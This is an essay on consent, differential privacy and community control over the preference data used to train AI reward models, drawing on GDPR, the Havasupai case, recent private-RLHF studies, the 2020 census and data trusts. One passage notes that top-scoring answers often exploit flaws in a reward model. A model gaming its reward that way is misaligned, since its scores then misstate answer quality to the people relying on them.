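The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, biometric identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 9 bans organisations from using such data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information the person has plainly made public, and some scientific research with legal safeguards.

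Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A company that relies on legitimate interests to process ordinary interview answers therefore needs a further justification when a user discusses her faith or illness.

A preference record can fall into a special category even if nobody asked about the contributor's background. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that partners' names, which a Lithuanian rule required officials to publish, were special-category data because they could reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a comment about praying before surgery would count because it reveals religion. It is less clear whether a handful of choices between two answers would count, because they may support only a weak guess about the contributor.

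The GDPR requires consent to be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Its preamble lets scientists ask for consent to an area of research if they cannot yet state the exact purpose, so broad consent can be lawful. American rules are looser. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that federal rules on human research do not cover work on samples or data stripped of identifying information.

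In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, which EU lawmakers took up in 2026. One change would add an exception for special-category data that remains in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. As proposed, this would not help a developer that records contributors' faith or sexuality on purpose. Another change, which could matter more for preference data, would narrow the definition of personal data, so that a coded record might not count as personal for a company that cannot tell whose it is. The EU's data protection authorities objected to the narrower definition in February 2026. A companion proposal would let more developers use special-category data to detect and correct bias, which supports the case for collecting it.

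### Harm to people who never signed

The migration research offended Havasupai who had given no blood. Drabiak-Syed (2016) argues in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* that researchers should count such cultural and group harms as genuine risks. Removing individuals' names does not prevent these harms. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a group can still suffer stigma if its name stays attached to the samples.

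People who volunteer preference data can consent only to their own risk, even when the data also exposes others. If 200 members of a community of 1,000 volunteer their ratings, a landlord's classifier trained on those ratings might also flag the other 800. A better consent form would not solve this, because the other 800 never see it.

Collective consent is a compromise in which representatives consider the risk to the group and each contributor considers the risk to herself. Requiring everyone affected to agree would go too far, because any one member could block a study that the rest wanted. There is little practical guidance on obtaining collective consent. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 guidelines and found that many offered general principles but no practical steps for following them, and that some were vague about reusing data.

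Harm to a group is also hard to address through the law. The Havasupai tribe tried to sue on behalf of all its members, but a federal court dismissed that part of the case. The settlement money went to 41 individuals, although the returned samples and the promised help with a clinic and a school were for the whole tribe.

### Withdrawal after training

Withdrawing consent becomes less effective as the data spreads. A collector can delete a contributor's records before publication, but afterward it can delete only its own copy. Once a developer has trained a model on the records, deleting them does not change the model.

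The surest way to remove a contributor's influence is to retrain the model without her data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. If there are 20 parts and all of a contributor's records are in one, the developer has to retrain only one of the 20 models. The advantage shrinks as more people withdraw. If 30 contributors spread randomly across the parts withdraw at once, the chance that a given part contains none of their records is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the developer would have to retrain about 16 of the 20 models. The method could work for a reward model, but any chatbot already trained on that model's scores would need retraining too.

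Regulators can force a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it required Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from their pictures. This remedy punishes misconduct, and a contributor who simply changes her mind cannot demand it. Withdrawing her data would also do almost nothing to stop inferences about her community. An honest consent form would offer only to leave her data out of future releases and training runs, and would state when the next one begins.

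### Payment, dependence and refusal

Consent means little if people lose too much by refusing. PRISM's participants received no pay for a stage they abandoned, so someone who became uneasy halfway through the conversations had a reason to continue. Because they kept their pay for completed stages, they would earn more by finishing and then withdrawing their data than by stopping partway. A collector could avoid this by paying for time spent and paying the same to people who skip sensitive questions.

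*A GDPR-Compliant Dynamic Consent Mobile Application* suggests that the CHRIS study ensures free consent by not paying participants. But unpaid work excludes people who need that time to earn money, and money is not the only source of pressure. The Havasupai hoped for help with a serious disease, and ASU let 15 of them attend summer courses free in exchange for the tribe's participation. A patient asked by her own clinic, or a worker asked by the labelling company she depends on for income, may also find it hard to say no.

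A process that respects refusal has to treat it as a normal result. In the Australian heart study, 66 of the 226 patients who were offered the consent website in person declined to use it but stayed in the study. Developers could report refusal rates for feedback projects, because a project that almost nobody refuses may be popular or hard to refuse. If a community's council turns a developer down, the developer should not keep approaching other local groups until one agrees to speak for everybody. It also should not train a model on whatever data it can find to imitate the community and then present the result as that community's view.

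The Havasupai could refuse only after the harm was done. Their lawyers wrote in 2003 that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic or give blood for medical tests. A community that learns it was misled may therefore avoid services it needs, as well as research.

### Who can speak for a community

Collective consent gives power to whoever represents the group, and this can silence people inside it. Suppose the elders of a religious community refuse a project on family advice because they dislike what younger women might say about divorce. The model then keeps its old defaults, and the women lose a chance to change them. Approval can also silence people if the elders choose who contributes. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin similarly warned in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that rights given to cultural groups can strengthen the men who lead them.

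The objection is weaker for a tribe with an elected council than for a group with self-appointed leaders. Some groups, such as gay people in a hostile country, have no safe way to choose representatives. Individual consent has a similar problem, because whoever happens to sign up on a crowdwork platform ends up representing the community to the developer, and other members cannot replace them.

One answer is to let the community's representatives decide whether a developer may publish a dataset or reward model under the community's name, while each member remains free to give feedback as an individual, without that label. The young women could still influence a general chatbot, because a developer can keep dissenting ratings without knowing who gave them. But nobody could learn from the data that members of their community disagree about divorce, which may be what the women wanted to make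 known.

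## What differential privacy protects, and what it costs small groups

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a stranger can learn about any one contributor's data from a released model, which a developer can't predict in a consent form. The developer adds random noise while collecting answers, training a model or publishing results, so that one person's data has little effect on the output. The noise barely matters when thousands of people share a view, but it can hide the views of a community with 40 contributors, which defeats the purpose if the developer collected the data to hear from that community.

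### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one entry, and a randomised procedure M, such as training a reward model with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much more likely one person's entry can make any result. The number ε (epsilon) sets this limit, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare results that break the limit. Researchers often set it at about one in 100,000. Suppose a result has a 10% chance without a woman's entry. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, its chance with her entry is at most e¹ × 10%, or about 27%.

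The limit holds whatever else an observer knows. In Jiang and colleagues' formulation, seeing the result can multiply or divide an observer's odds about a contributor's choice by at most e^ε. An observer who starts out 50–50 on which of two answers the contributor picked can become at most 73% sure when ε is 1, 95% when it is 3 and 99.97% when it is 8. The real risk may be well below the limit, but a guarantee with a large ε does not rule out an observer becoming nearly certain.

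### Randomised response

The simplest method is older than the definition. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response as a way to ask embarrassing survey questions. For a choice between answers A and B, the contributor's device keeps her true answer with probability

q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of answers and flips 27%, so anyone who reads "A" in the file cannot be sure that she chose A.

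The developer knows how often answers flip, and can therefore correct the total. If a share p of the group truly prefers A, the expected share of reports for A is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = (reported share − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

If 70% of a large group prefer A, about 59% of the reports will be for A, and the formula turns this back into 70%.

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by 2q − 1, which is only 0.46 at ε = 1. For n people who split evenly, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is:

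0.5 / (√n × (2q − 1))

The standard error is 17 percentage points for 40 people and 1.7 for 4,000. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so an evenly split community of 40 could appear to favour one answer by 80% to 20%.

| ε | Answers kept | What 40 noisy answers are worth | Standard error, 40 people | Standard error, 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.4 answers | 32 points | 3.2 points |
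| 1 | 73% | 8.5 answers | 17 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 88% | 23 answers | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 95% | 33 answers | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| No noise | 100% | 40 answers | 8 points | 0.8 points |

The third column uses a result from *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025), which shows that n noisy labels carry about as much information as (2q − 1)² × n labels without noise. At ε = 1, a developer would therefore need labels from about 187 members of a community to learn what it could learn from 40 without noise.

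The estimate loses much less accuracy if contributors trust a collector with their true answers, because the collector can then add noise once, to the total. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, typically changes the number of people who chose A by about 1.4 at ε = 1. In a group of 40, that is 3.5 percentage points, and the overall standard error is about 9 points instead of 17. A small community with good reason to distrust the developer therefore gives up the most accuracy to protect itself.

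### One label, one record or one person

The definition limits the effect of one entry, and researchers disagree about what an entry should be.

- Protecting a label hides which answer a contributor preferred, but treats the prompt and both answers as public. This suits someone who rates machine-written replies to public questions.
- Protecting a record covers the prompt and answers as well. This matters when contributors write their own prompts. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about early-onset Parkinson's disease. The question alone could identify him.
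- Protecting a person covers everything that one contributor supplied.

The difference matters because privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, a contributor's total ε is the sum of the ε values for each of her comparisons. If she makes 67 comparisons, each with an ε of 0.5, her total is 67 × 0.5 = 33.5. Since e^33.5 is about 350 trillion, the guarantee puts no useful limit on what an observer could learn about her.

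That is the worst case, in which none of her answers is flipped, and more careful accounting can lower the total. But even a typical set of 67 noisy answers would be a few thousand times more likely to come from her than from someone who disagreed with her on every question. Keeping her total ε at 0.5 would limit each comparison to an ε of 0.0075. Her device would then keep 50.2% of her answers and flip the rest, making them almost random.

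*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a fixed total ε across each person's comparisons makes randomised response less accurate as each person contributes more. Doubling the comparisons doubles the number of labels but halves the ε for each, which cuts the information in each label to about a quarter. In one test, 1,800 users supplied 50 comparisons each. With a total ε of 3 per person, those 90,000 noisy labels would be worth only about 81 labels without noise.

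### Where the noise can go

The developer can add noise at a later stage instead of flipping labels. This usually reduces accuracy less, but it requires contributors to trust whoever holds the true answers.

| Place | Method | Who sees the true answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Flip some choices at random | Nobody else, if contributors' devices do it | Needs many contributors |
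| Aggregation | Draw a group's answer at random, favouring popular ones | The collector | Small groups often get the wrong answer |
| Gradients | Limit and blur each example's effect on training | The developer | Slow, and harmful to large models' quality |
| Reward model | Add noise only when training the reward model | The developer | The chatbot depends on a noisy reward model |
| Answer selection | Add noise to scores when choosing a reply | The developer | The privacy cost grows with every reply |

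When aggregating answers, a collector can use the exponential mechanism, which selects each answer with probability proportional to e^(ε × votes / 2). Suppose 60% of a group prefer A and the rest prefer B. In a group of 10, A leads by two votes, so at ε = 1 the odds of selecting A are e to 1, a 73% chance. In a group of 40, A leads by eight votes and the chance is 98%. In a group of 4,000, selecting A is practically certain.

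A gradient is the set of changes to a model's parameters that would make it fit an example better. In the standard method, DP-SGD, the developer clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed size. The developer then averages the gradients from a batch of examples, adds noise and updates the model.

Cho and Sun use this method only on the reward model. Anything a developer computes only from a differentially private result has the same privacy guarantee. The developer can therefore use the reward model to choose among a chatbot's answers, as long as nobody goes back to the original records. Methods that add noise while training both the reward model and the main model must split either the data or the ε between them.

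In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and add noise to its scores each time they are used to pick a reply. This can improve the answers, because the highest score often goes to an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In one test on school maths problems, choosing the top-scoring of 4,096 answers lowered accuracy by 1.9% compared with the language model's ordinary answers. A more cautious selection method raised it by 2.0% without noise and 1.7% with noise.

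This evidence concerns maths and science questions with correct answers, and may not apply to questions about faith or family. The guarantee also requires the developer to know the most that one person's data could change any score, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. Privacy loss adds up as the system answers more questions, and Jain and colleagues allowed a total ε of 50 when testing how many it could answer. Anyone who obtained the reward model could avoid the noise.

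### What private training has cost in quality

Four recent studies trained language models on preference data with differential privacy. Their results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, measures and units of protection. In the table, accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, in comparisons it was not trained on. Win rate is how often a model's answer beat the one it was compared with.

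| Study | Unit protected | ε | Result with privacy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One label | 0.1, 0.5, 2 | Win rates of 53.0%, 55.4%, 60.7% | 53.8% before preference training, 70.4% with ordinary DPO |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | One label | 0.5, 1 | Accuracy of 59.4%, 63.6% | 64.8% without noise |
| Cho and Sun | One record | 0.5, 1, 2 | Accuracy of 58.9%, 59.4%, 59.7% | No figure without noise |
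| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | One person | 3, 8 | Win rates of 39%, 63% | Opponent is the model before preference training |

Jiang and colleagues reported the smallest loss, in a study that used about 161,000 conversations collected by Anthropic. In direct preference optimization (DPO), reversing a label changes a training step along only one line, so they add noise only along that line. At ε = 1, the model takes an enlarged step towards the preferred answer 73% of the time and a step in the opposite direction 27% of the time. They size the steps so that, on average, the model moves as it would in ordinary training.

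Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points at ε = 1. The stricter setting of ε = 0.5 affected some models more than others. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers, the private version of Qwen2.5-3B beat the ordinary version 48.7% of the time, while the private version of Pythia-2.8B won 40.2% of the time. The noise also nearly eliminated memorisation of individual choices. An attacker's extra advantage on training examples fell from 9.8 points with standard DPO to 0.01.

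Protecting whole records was much harder. When Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to the same task, accuracy was only 55% even at ε = 16, and training took six times as long. Cho and Sun did better by training only the last layer of a reward model, on 32,000 conversations. Their accuracy barely changed as ε rose, which they attribute to the limits of the frozen layers. Without a noise-free version for comparison, we can't tell how much privacy reduced quality. Their approach clearly beat their private versions of DPO and of the full two-stage method, which scored 52% to 53%, close to chance.

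Wu and colleagues simulated contributors who flip their own labels before the developer sees them. At ε = 2, their model improved about 42% as much as one trained with ordinary DPO, and at ε = 0.1 it did not improve. Some of the gap may come from their training method, which differs from DPO in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues protected everything each person contributed by averaging each user's gradients before adding noise, so 50 comparisons from one user count as a single contribution. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, every private method they tested at ε = 3 lost more often than it won against a model with no preference training. Their own method was useful at ε = 8, where e^ε is about 3,000. Contributors who give many answers most need this whole-person protection, but it also reduces quality the most. None of the four studies reported quality separately for small communities.

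### Testing the World Values Survey defence

Qi and colleagues showed that a model trained on World Values Survey answers could reveal which region a record came from. They also tested three defences. They took 94 survey questions, had a language model write 20 versions of each, and trained models to predict a population's typical answer. They measured the average error as a share of the answer scale.

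| Method | Lowest error | ε |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 9.2% | – |
| Randomised response | 8.9% | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 12.9% | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 14.5% | 513 |

Randomised response can seem to protect privacy with no downside when ε is large, because it changes almost no labels. For a question with four possible answers, the chance of changing a label is 3 / (e^ε + 3). At ε = 9, that is about 0.00037. Across 1,500 training labels, the expected number of changes is 0.56, and there is a 57% chance that none changes. At ε = 16, the expected number is 0.0005, so the randomised training data is almost certainly identical to the original.

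Near-original accuracy is expected at these settings because the training labels are the same, so it doesn't show that privacy can be protected with little loss of accuracy. The slightly lower error at ε = 16 must come from something other than the noise, such as chance differences between training runs. Qi and colleagues calculate the flip rate at ε = 9 and acknowledge that large values of ε offer limited practical protection.

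Their second experiment is more informative because it includes stricter privacy settings. They trained a model on survey answers from many countries and measured how closely its answers matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. With randomised response, it was 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. Training at ε = 1 therefore kept 40% of the improvement, which is impressive because that setting replaces about half of all labels on a four-option question.

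In the first experiment, each label is the median answer of a whole population, and one respondent can rarely change a median. The noise therefore hides a group's answer more than any individual's, but it is a weak defence against group inference because each question appears in 20 versions and the method randomises each version separately. At ε = 1, about 47% of the versions would keep the true answer, while each wrong answer would appear in about 17%. Anyone who saw the labels could usually find the true answer by picking the most common one. Stronger noise would prevent this, but would also hide the values that the model was supposed to learn.

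### Why noise and clipping hurt minorities more

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s.

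| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, but combining them reduced it much further. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for other digits, because the model had seen few 8s and fitted them badly. If a developer clips every gradient to a length of 1, a common digit with a gradient of 3 loses two-thirds of its influence, while an 8 loses eleven-twelfths. The developer then adds the same noise to the whole batch, and two or three similar examples are too few to outweigh it, though dozens can be enough.

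The researchers also trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces. Here too, differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the smaller group, the darker-skinned faces.

Reward models can have the same problem. Once a model has learned the majority's preferences, a dissenter's choices produce larger gradients than a typical contributor's. If the model gives answer A a 73% chance of being preferred, a choice of B has about 2.7 times as much influence as a choice of A. Clipping can remove the extra influence that would have taught the model that some people disagree.

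Cho and Sun's approach avoids part of this problem. When a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model, each gradient has a known maximum length, so the developer can set the clipping limit at that length and shrink almost no gradients. The noise still affects small groups more than large ones.

At each training step, Zhang and colleagues' method compares users' average gradients and drops outliers, which lets the developer add less noise. In a batch of 100 users, it always excludes anyone whose gradient is close to fewer than 50 of the others, and always keeps anyone whose gradient is close to at least 67. If 5% of users belong to a community with distinctive values, the method could discard all of them, however much they agree with one another. Whether it does depends on how similar two gradients must be to count as close. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect on minorities.

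### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy in the 2020 census, which made the method's drawbacks for small populations a practical question for hundreds of tribes. The bureau adopted it because its researchers had reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables, matched them with commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Small minorities also had the most to gain from the noise that differential privacy adds, because their members are the easiest to single out.

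The bureau added noise to its counts and then adjusted them so that no count was negative and the figures for smaller areas added up to exact state totals. These adjustments tend to raise very small counts and lower larger ones. In 2019, the bureau published a trial version using 2010 data and a total ε of 6. Gus Wezerek and David Van Riper reported in *The New York Times* in 2020 that the trial version changed the population of Kalawao County in Hawaii from 90 to 716.

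The National Congress of American Indians warned that such errors could make the figures unreliable for small reservations and Alaska Native villages. An error of 30 people that hardly matters to a city of 100,000 is a tenth of the population of a village of 300. Tribal governments use census data to plan housing and schools, and federal agencies use it to divide up funding.

The bureau responded by raising the total ε to 19.61 for the redistricting figures it released in 2021. It also processed tribal areas separately from the land around them, which made their totals more accurate. It aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time in areas with 500 people or more, but many tribal communities are smaller. The bureau gained much of the added accuracy by weakening the formal guarantee, since e^19.61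 is about 330 million.

The tribal figures were affected by undercounting as well as noise. The bureau estimated that the 2020 census had undercounted American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations by 5.64%. At that rate, the count for a community of 590 people would be about 33 too low. Researchers can allow for noise because the bureau published its method, but an undercount consistently makes a community look smaller than it is.

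### Can separate estimates reduce the gap?

A developer can reduce the gap by estimating each group's preferences separately, which is called stratification. The majority then cannot outweigh a small community in a single average. Stratification need not increase anyone's ε if each contributor belongs to only one group, because a developer can analyse every group at ε = 1 and each person's total is still 1.

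Stratification lets a developer put more effort into the groups that need it, for example by recruiting 187 members of a community instead of 40. But that may be impossible in a small community, and it would require collecting data from more of its members. The developer could instead use a larger ε for the small group, but this would weaken protection for the people most likely to need it.

Another option is to combine a group's noisy estimate with the figure for the whole population. Suppose 50% of the population prefer answer A, and 40 noisy responses suggest that 70% of a community do. If communities typically differ from the population by about 10 points, and the noisy estimate is typically off by about 17, a standard formula gives the community's estimate a weight of 10² / (10² + 17²), or about 26%, for a combined estimate of 55%. This will usually be closer to the truth than the noisy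 figure, but it makes an unusual community look more like the majority.

Separate estimates also require the developer to know which group each contributor belongs to, and randomised response on the answers does not hide that. The developer could randomise group membership too, but this would make estimates for a small group very inaccurate. If 40 out of 4,000 contributors belong to a community and each contributor's recorded membership has a 27% chance of being flipped, the file will list about 29 actual members and 1,065 other people.

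### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy hides whether one person's data affected a result but, by design, preserves the general pattern, so it does little to prevent inferences about a group. Suppose 140 of 200 volunteers from a religious community prefer medical advice that suggests consulting the family. Laplace noise at ε = 1 will typically change the count of 140 by one or two. The estimate stays close to 70% and is almost as useful to a landlord or seller as the exact figure. Similar noise would not have protected Japanese Americans from the army in 1942, because changing a block's count by one or two would not hide that dozens of them lived there.

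Noise that a developer adds during training or publication also leaves the original records unchanged. The developer can still sell them or use them for a new purpose, a court can order their disclosure, and a thief can steal them. If contributors' own devices add noise to their choices before sending them, the collector never has the true choices. Contributors still need software that they, or someone they trust, can check. The collector may also still know who took part and what they wrote in their profiles.

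Protecting labels does not protect prompts or comments. A contributor might explain her choice by writing that her imam would disagree with the other answer. Flipping the label would not hide her religion, and the comment would still reveal which answer she preferred. Jiang and colleagues warn that their method is not enough when the text itself is sensitive. Record-level training limits what a model reveals about a prompt, but if the developer also publishes the prompts and comments, readers can see them in full.

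## How communities can control the data themselves

Whoever holds the original preference records decides whether to sell them, reuse them or fight a court order for them. Under community control, a body accountable to the contributors or their community makes those decisions. It can refuse a developer's request, attach conditions, or answer the developer's question without handing over any records.

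### How a data trust works

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds something for the benefit of another. In a data trust, trustees control data, or legal rights over data, and owe a duty to the people the data concerns. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed that people pool their data rights so that trustees can bargain for them as a group.

Suppose a migrants' association sets up a trust for members who rate chatbot answers about housing and the police. It could work as follows.

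1. Members place their rights over the ratings in the trust. A founding document, the trust deed, names the trustees and sets out the permitted uses. The members who contribute are usually also the beneficiaries, meaning the people the trust must serve.
2. A developer applies for access. It explains which records it wants, what it will train, who will see the records and how long it will keep them.
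3. The trustees compare the request with the deed, and consult members if the deed requires it. They owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty. They can draw a salary but cannot profit from the trust, so a trustee who owned shares in the developer would have a conflict of interest.
4. If the trustees agree, they sign a contract with the developer. It might ban resale and attempts to identify anyone, limit use to one model, set a deletion date and allow inspections.
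5. If the developer breaks the contract, the trustees can cut off access and sue. If the trustees neglect their duty, members can take them to court.

In a case against the trustees, the trustees must prove that they acted loyally and prudently. This helps members, who would otherwise have to prove carelessness from records they may never have seen. But the trust has only an ordinary contract claim against the developer, and it must discover the breach before it can sue.

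Some scholars have suggested that technology companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. Delacroix and Lawrence reject this idea because a company cannot be wholly loyal to the people whose data it holds while trying to earn as much as possible from that data for its shareholders.

Lawyers disagree about whether a data trust is possible. A 2019 report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that data is not the kind of property a trust can hold. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust can hold rights, as when a trustee holds a bank account for someone else. They concede the more practical problem that European law does not yet let people hand a trustee their rights to access, move or erase their data. This matters less for new preference data than for, say, old social media posts, because the trust can collect the ratings itself instead of demanding them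 from a company.

Delacroix and Lawrence also suggest that people could place genetic data in a trust for the benefit of their relatives. A similar trust for preference data might protect people whom individual consent leaves out. If 200 people in a community of 1,000 contribute ratings, the trust deed could name all 1,000 as beneficiaries. The trustees would then have a legal duty to consider the 800 who did not sign consent forms.

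### Cooperatives, licences and other arrangements

People call many kinds of organisation "data trusts", but the legal differences between them affect who makes decisions about the data and what a contributor can do about a bad decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What constrains the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees | A duty of loyalty that courts enforce | Costly to set up |
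| Data cooperative | Members, or a board they elect | The cooperative's own rules | A majority can outvote a minority |
| Community licence | Whoever holds rights in the dataset | The licence terms, which bind its users | The holder has to detect breaches |
| EU data intermediary | Usually each person, through the service | Regulation by national authorities | Need not give the community a vote |
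| Existing body, such as a tribe, union or patient group | Its council or committee | Its constitution and members | May not represent everyone affected |

Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) describes Driver's Seat, a cooperative of ride-hailing and delivery drivers in the United States. Members pooled data about their work to learn how to earn more. A cooperative suits people who want to use the data themselves, but those who would rather delegate decisions about it are better served by a trust.

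The EU's Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023 to services that connect people with organisations seeking their data. Such a service must notify a national authority and cannot use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making this regime voluntary.

For a small project, an existing organisation is often the only affordable choice. If a comparison takes two minutes and contributors earn £9 an hour, 5,000 comparisons cost about £1,500 in pay. Drafting a trust deed and paying trustees could easily cost more. A patient group already has a committee that its members can vote out, although they elected that committee for a different purpose.

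### The OCAP and CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have done much of the practical work on community control, partly because outsiders have so often studied them without giving anything back. In Canada, the First Nations Information Governance Centre promotes four principles known as OCAP:

- Ownership: a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information.
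- Control: it decides how others collect, use and share that information.
- Access: it can see information about itself, whoever holds it.
- Possession: it physically holds the data, which makes the other principles easier to enforce.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, describes the result as a separate sphere of data management outside the state's jurisdiction and suggests that other societies could consider it.

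The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles encourage researchers to make data easier to share by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE complements them by addressing who benefits from that sharing and who has authority over the data.

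A developer could obtain valid consent from every contributor and still fall short of both sets of principles. If it stored the only copy of a First Nation's ratings, the nation would lack possession. If it used the ratings to improve a product that the community could not afford, the community would get little collective benefit. Neither set is law, so a community needs a contract, a funder's rule or its own legislation to enforce the principles.

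### Te Hiku Media

The best-known working example is Te Hiku Media, a charitable radio and technology organisation in New Zealand that belongs collectively to five iwi (Māori tribes) in the far north. It began broadcasting in 1990 and built a large archive of Māori speech, much of it from elders. To train speech recognition software, it also needed recordings with matching text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech.

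Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains the organisation's rules for its recordings. Te Hiku regards itself as their guardian, not their owner, and calls this guardianship *kaitiakitanga*. It does not release the data openly, and it judges requests by Māori custom. Any benefit must return to the people the data came from. Te Hiku argues that open release would mostly help outsiders, because few Indigenous communities have the money and computers to exploit the data.

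Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship of the data to models trained on it and to tools built from those models. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants to use the organisation's language tools must sign a binding agreement that bans surveillance, tracking and mining Māori data. An AI developer could adopt such a ban for a reward model trained on a community's preferences.

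*Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) gives the software's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. The government funded much of the work, including with a grant of about NZ$13 million in 2019. The project produced a useful product under community control, but few communities could count on that much public money.

Te Hiku's licence binds only people who want something from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori speech, and Te Hiku criticised this as a form of colonisation. Kukutai adds that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. A community can therefore guard its own archive well and still have little power over a company that gathers similar material elsewhere.

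Community control can also make small-area data useful to the people it describes. Kukutai reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used neighbourhood-level vaccination figures to decide where to send outreach teams. The US Army used equally local census tables against Japanese Americans in 1942. Neither the tribes nor the Army needed names, and the outcome depended on who had the figures and what they wanted to do with them.

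### Licences for African languages

Researchers in Africa have tried to put similar ideas into standard licences. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) examines the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed. Users in developing countries can copy and adapt a dataset if they credit the source and share their versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before they start, such as money, computing power, training or a role in developing the system.

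By April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. The people who made the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski points out that it is unclear how a community would enforce the benefit-sharing rule against a company that ignored it, and that the rule omits China, home to several of the largest AI developers, because the World Bank did not class it as a high-income country.

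*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related licence that distinguishes Africa from the rest of the world. Its first dataset contains ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, a South African language, and ITWeb reports that payments from foreign companies are meant to fund further collection. Both licences remain exceptions. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) finds that Creative Commons licences dominate African-language datasets, and that even some datasets with these licences cannot legally be combined and published as one. Each new community licence could make combining datasets harder.

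These licences mainly address unfair profit, not surveillance. Under NOODL's terms as Tarkowski describes them, a security agency in a developing country could use a dataset without giving anything back. That may be acceptable for recordings of people reading sentences aloud, but for ratings of answers about the police, a community would need limits on use as well as a share of the benefits.

### Trusts that stalled

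In 2018, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an independent trust to govern data from sensors in a new district on Toronto's waterfront. Critics objected that the company had designed the body that would oversee it. Sidewalk dropped the proposal in October 2019, after negotiations with the public agency in charge of the site. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

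British pilots of data trusts have mostly been short. The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three with government money, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. Tech Monitor reports that they lasted three months, until the end of March 2019. The ODI then called for funding to take pilots into a next phase. In 2022, the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme based at Cambridge, announced pilots in the fishing town of Brixham and in a Scottish study of pregnancy and childhood (Gardner, 2022). Aapti Institute and the ODI surveyed 45 people who worked on such projects or related subjects, and concluded that delivering every function of a data trust "remains a challenge".

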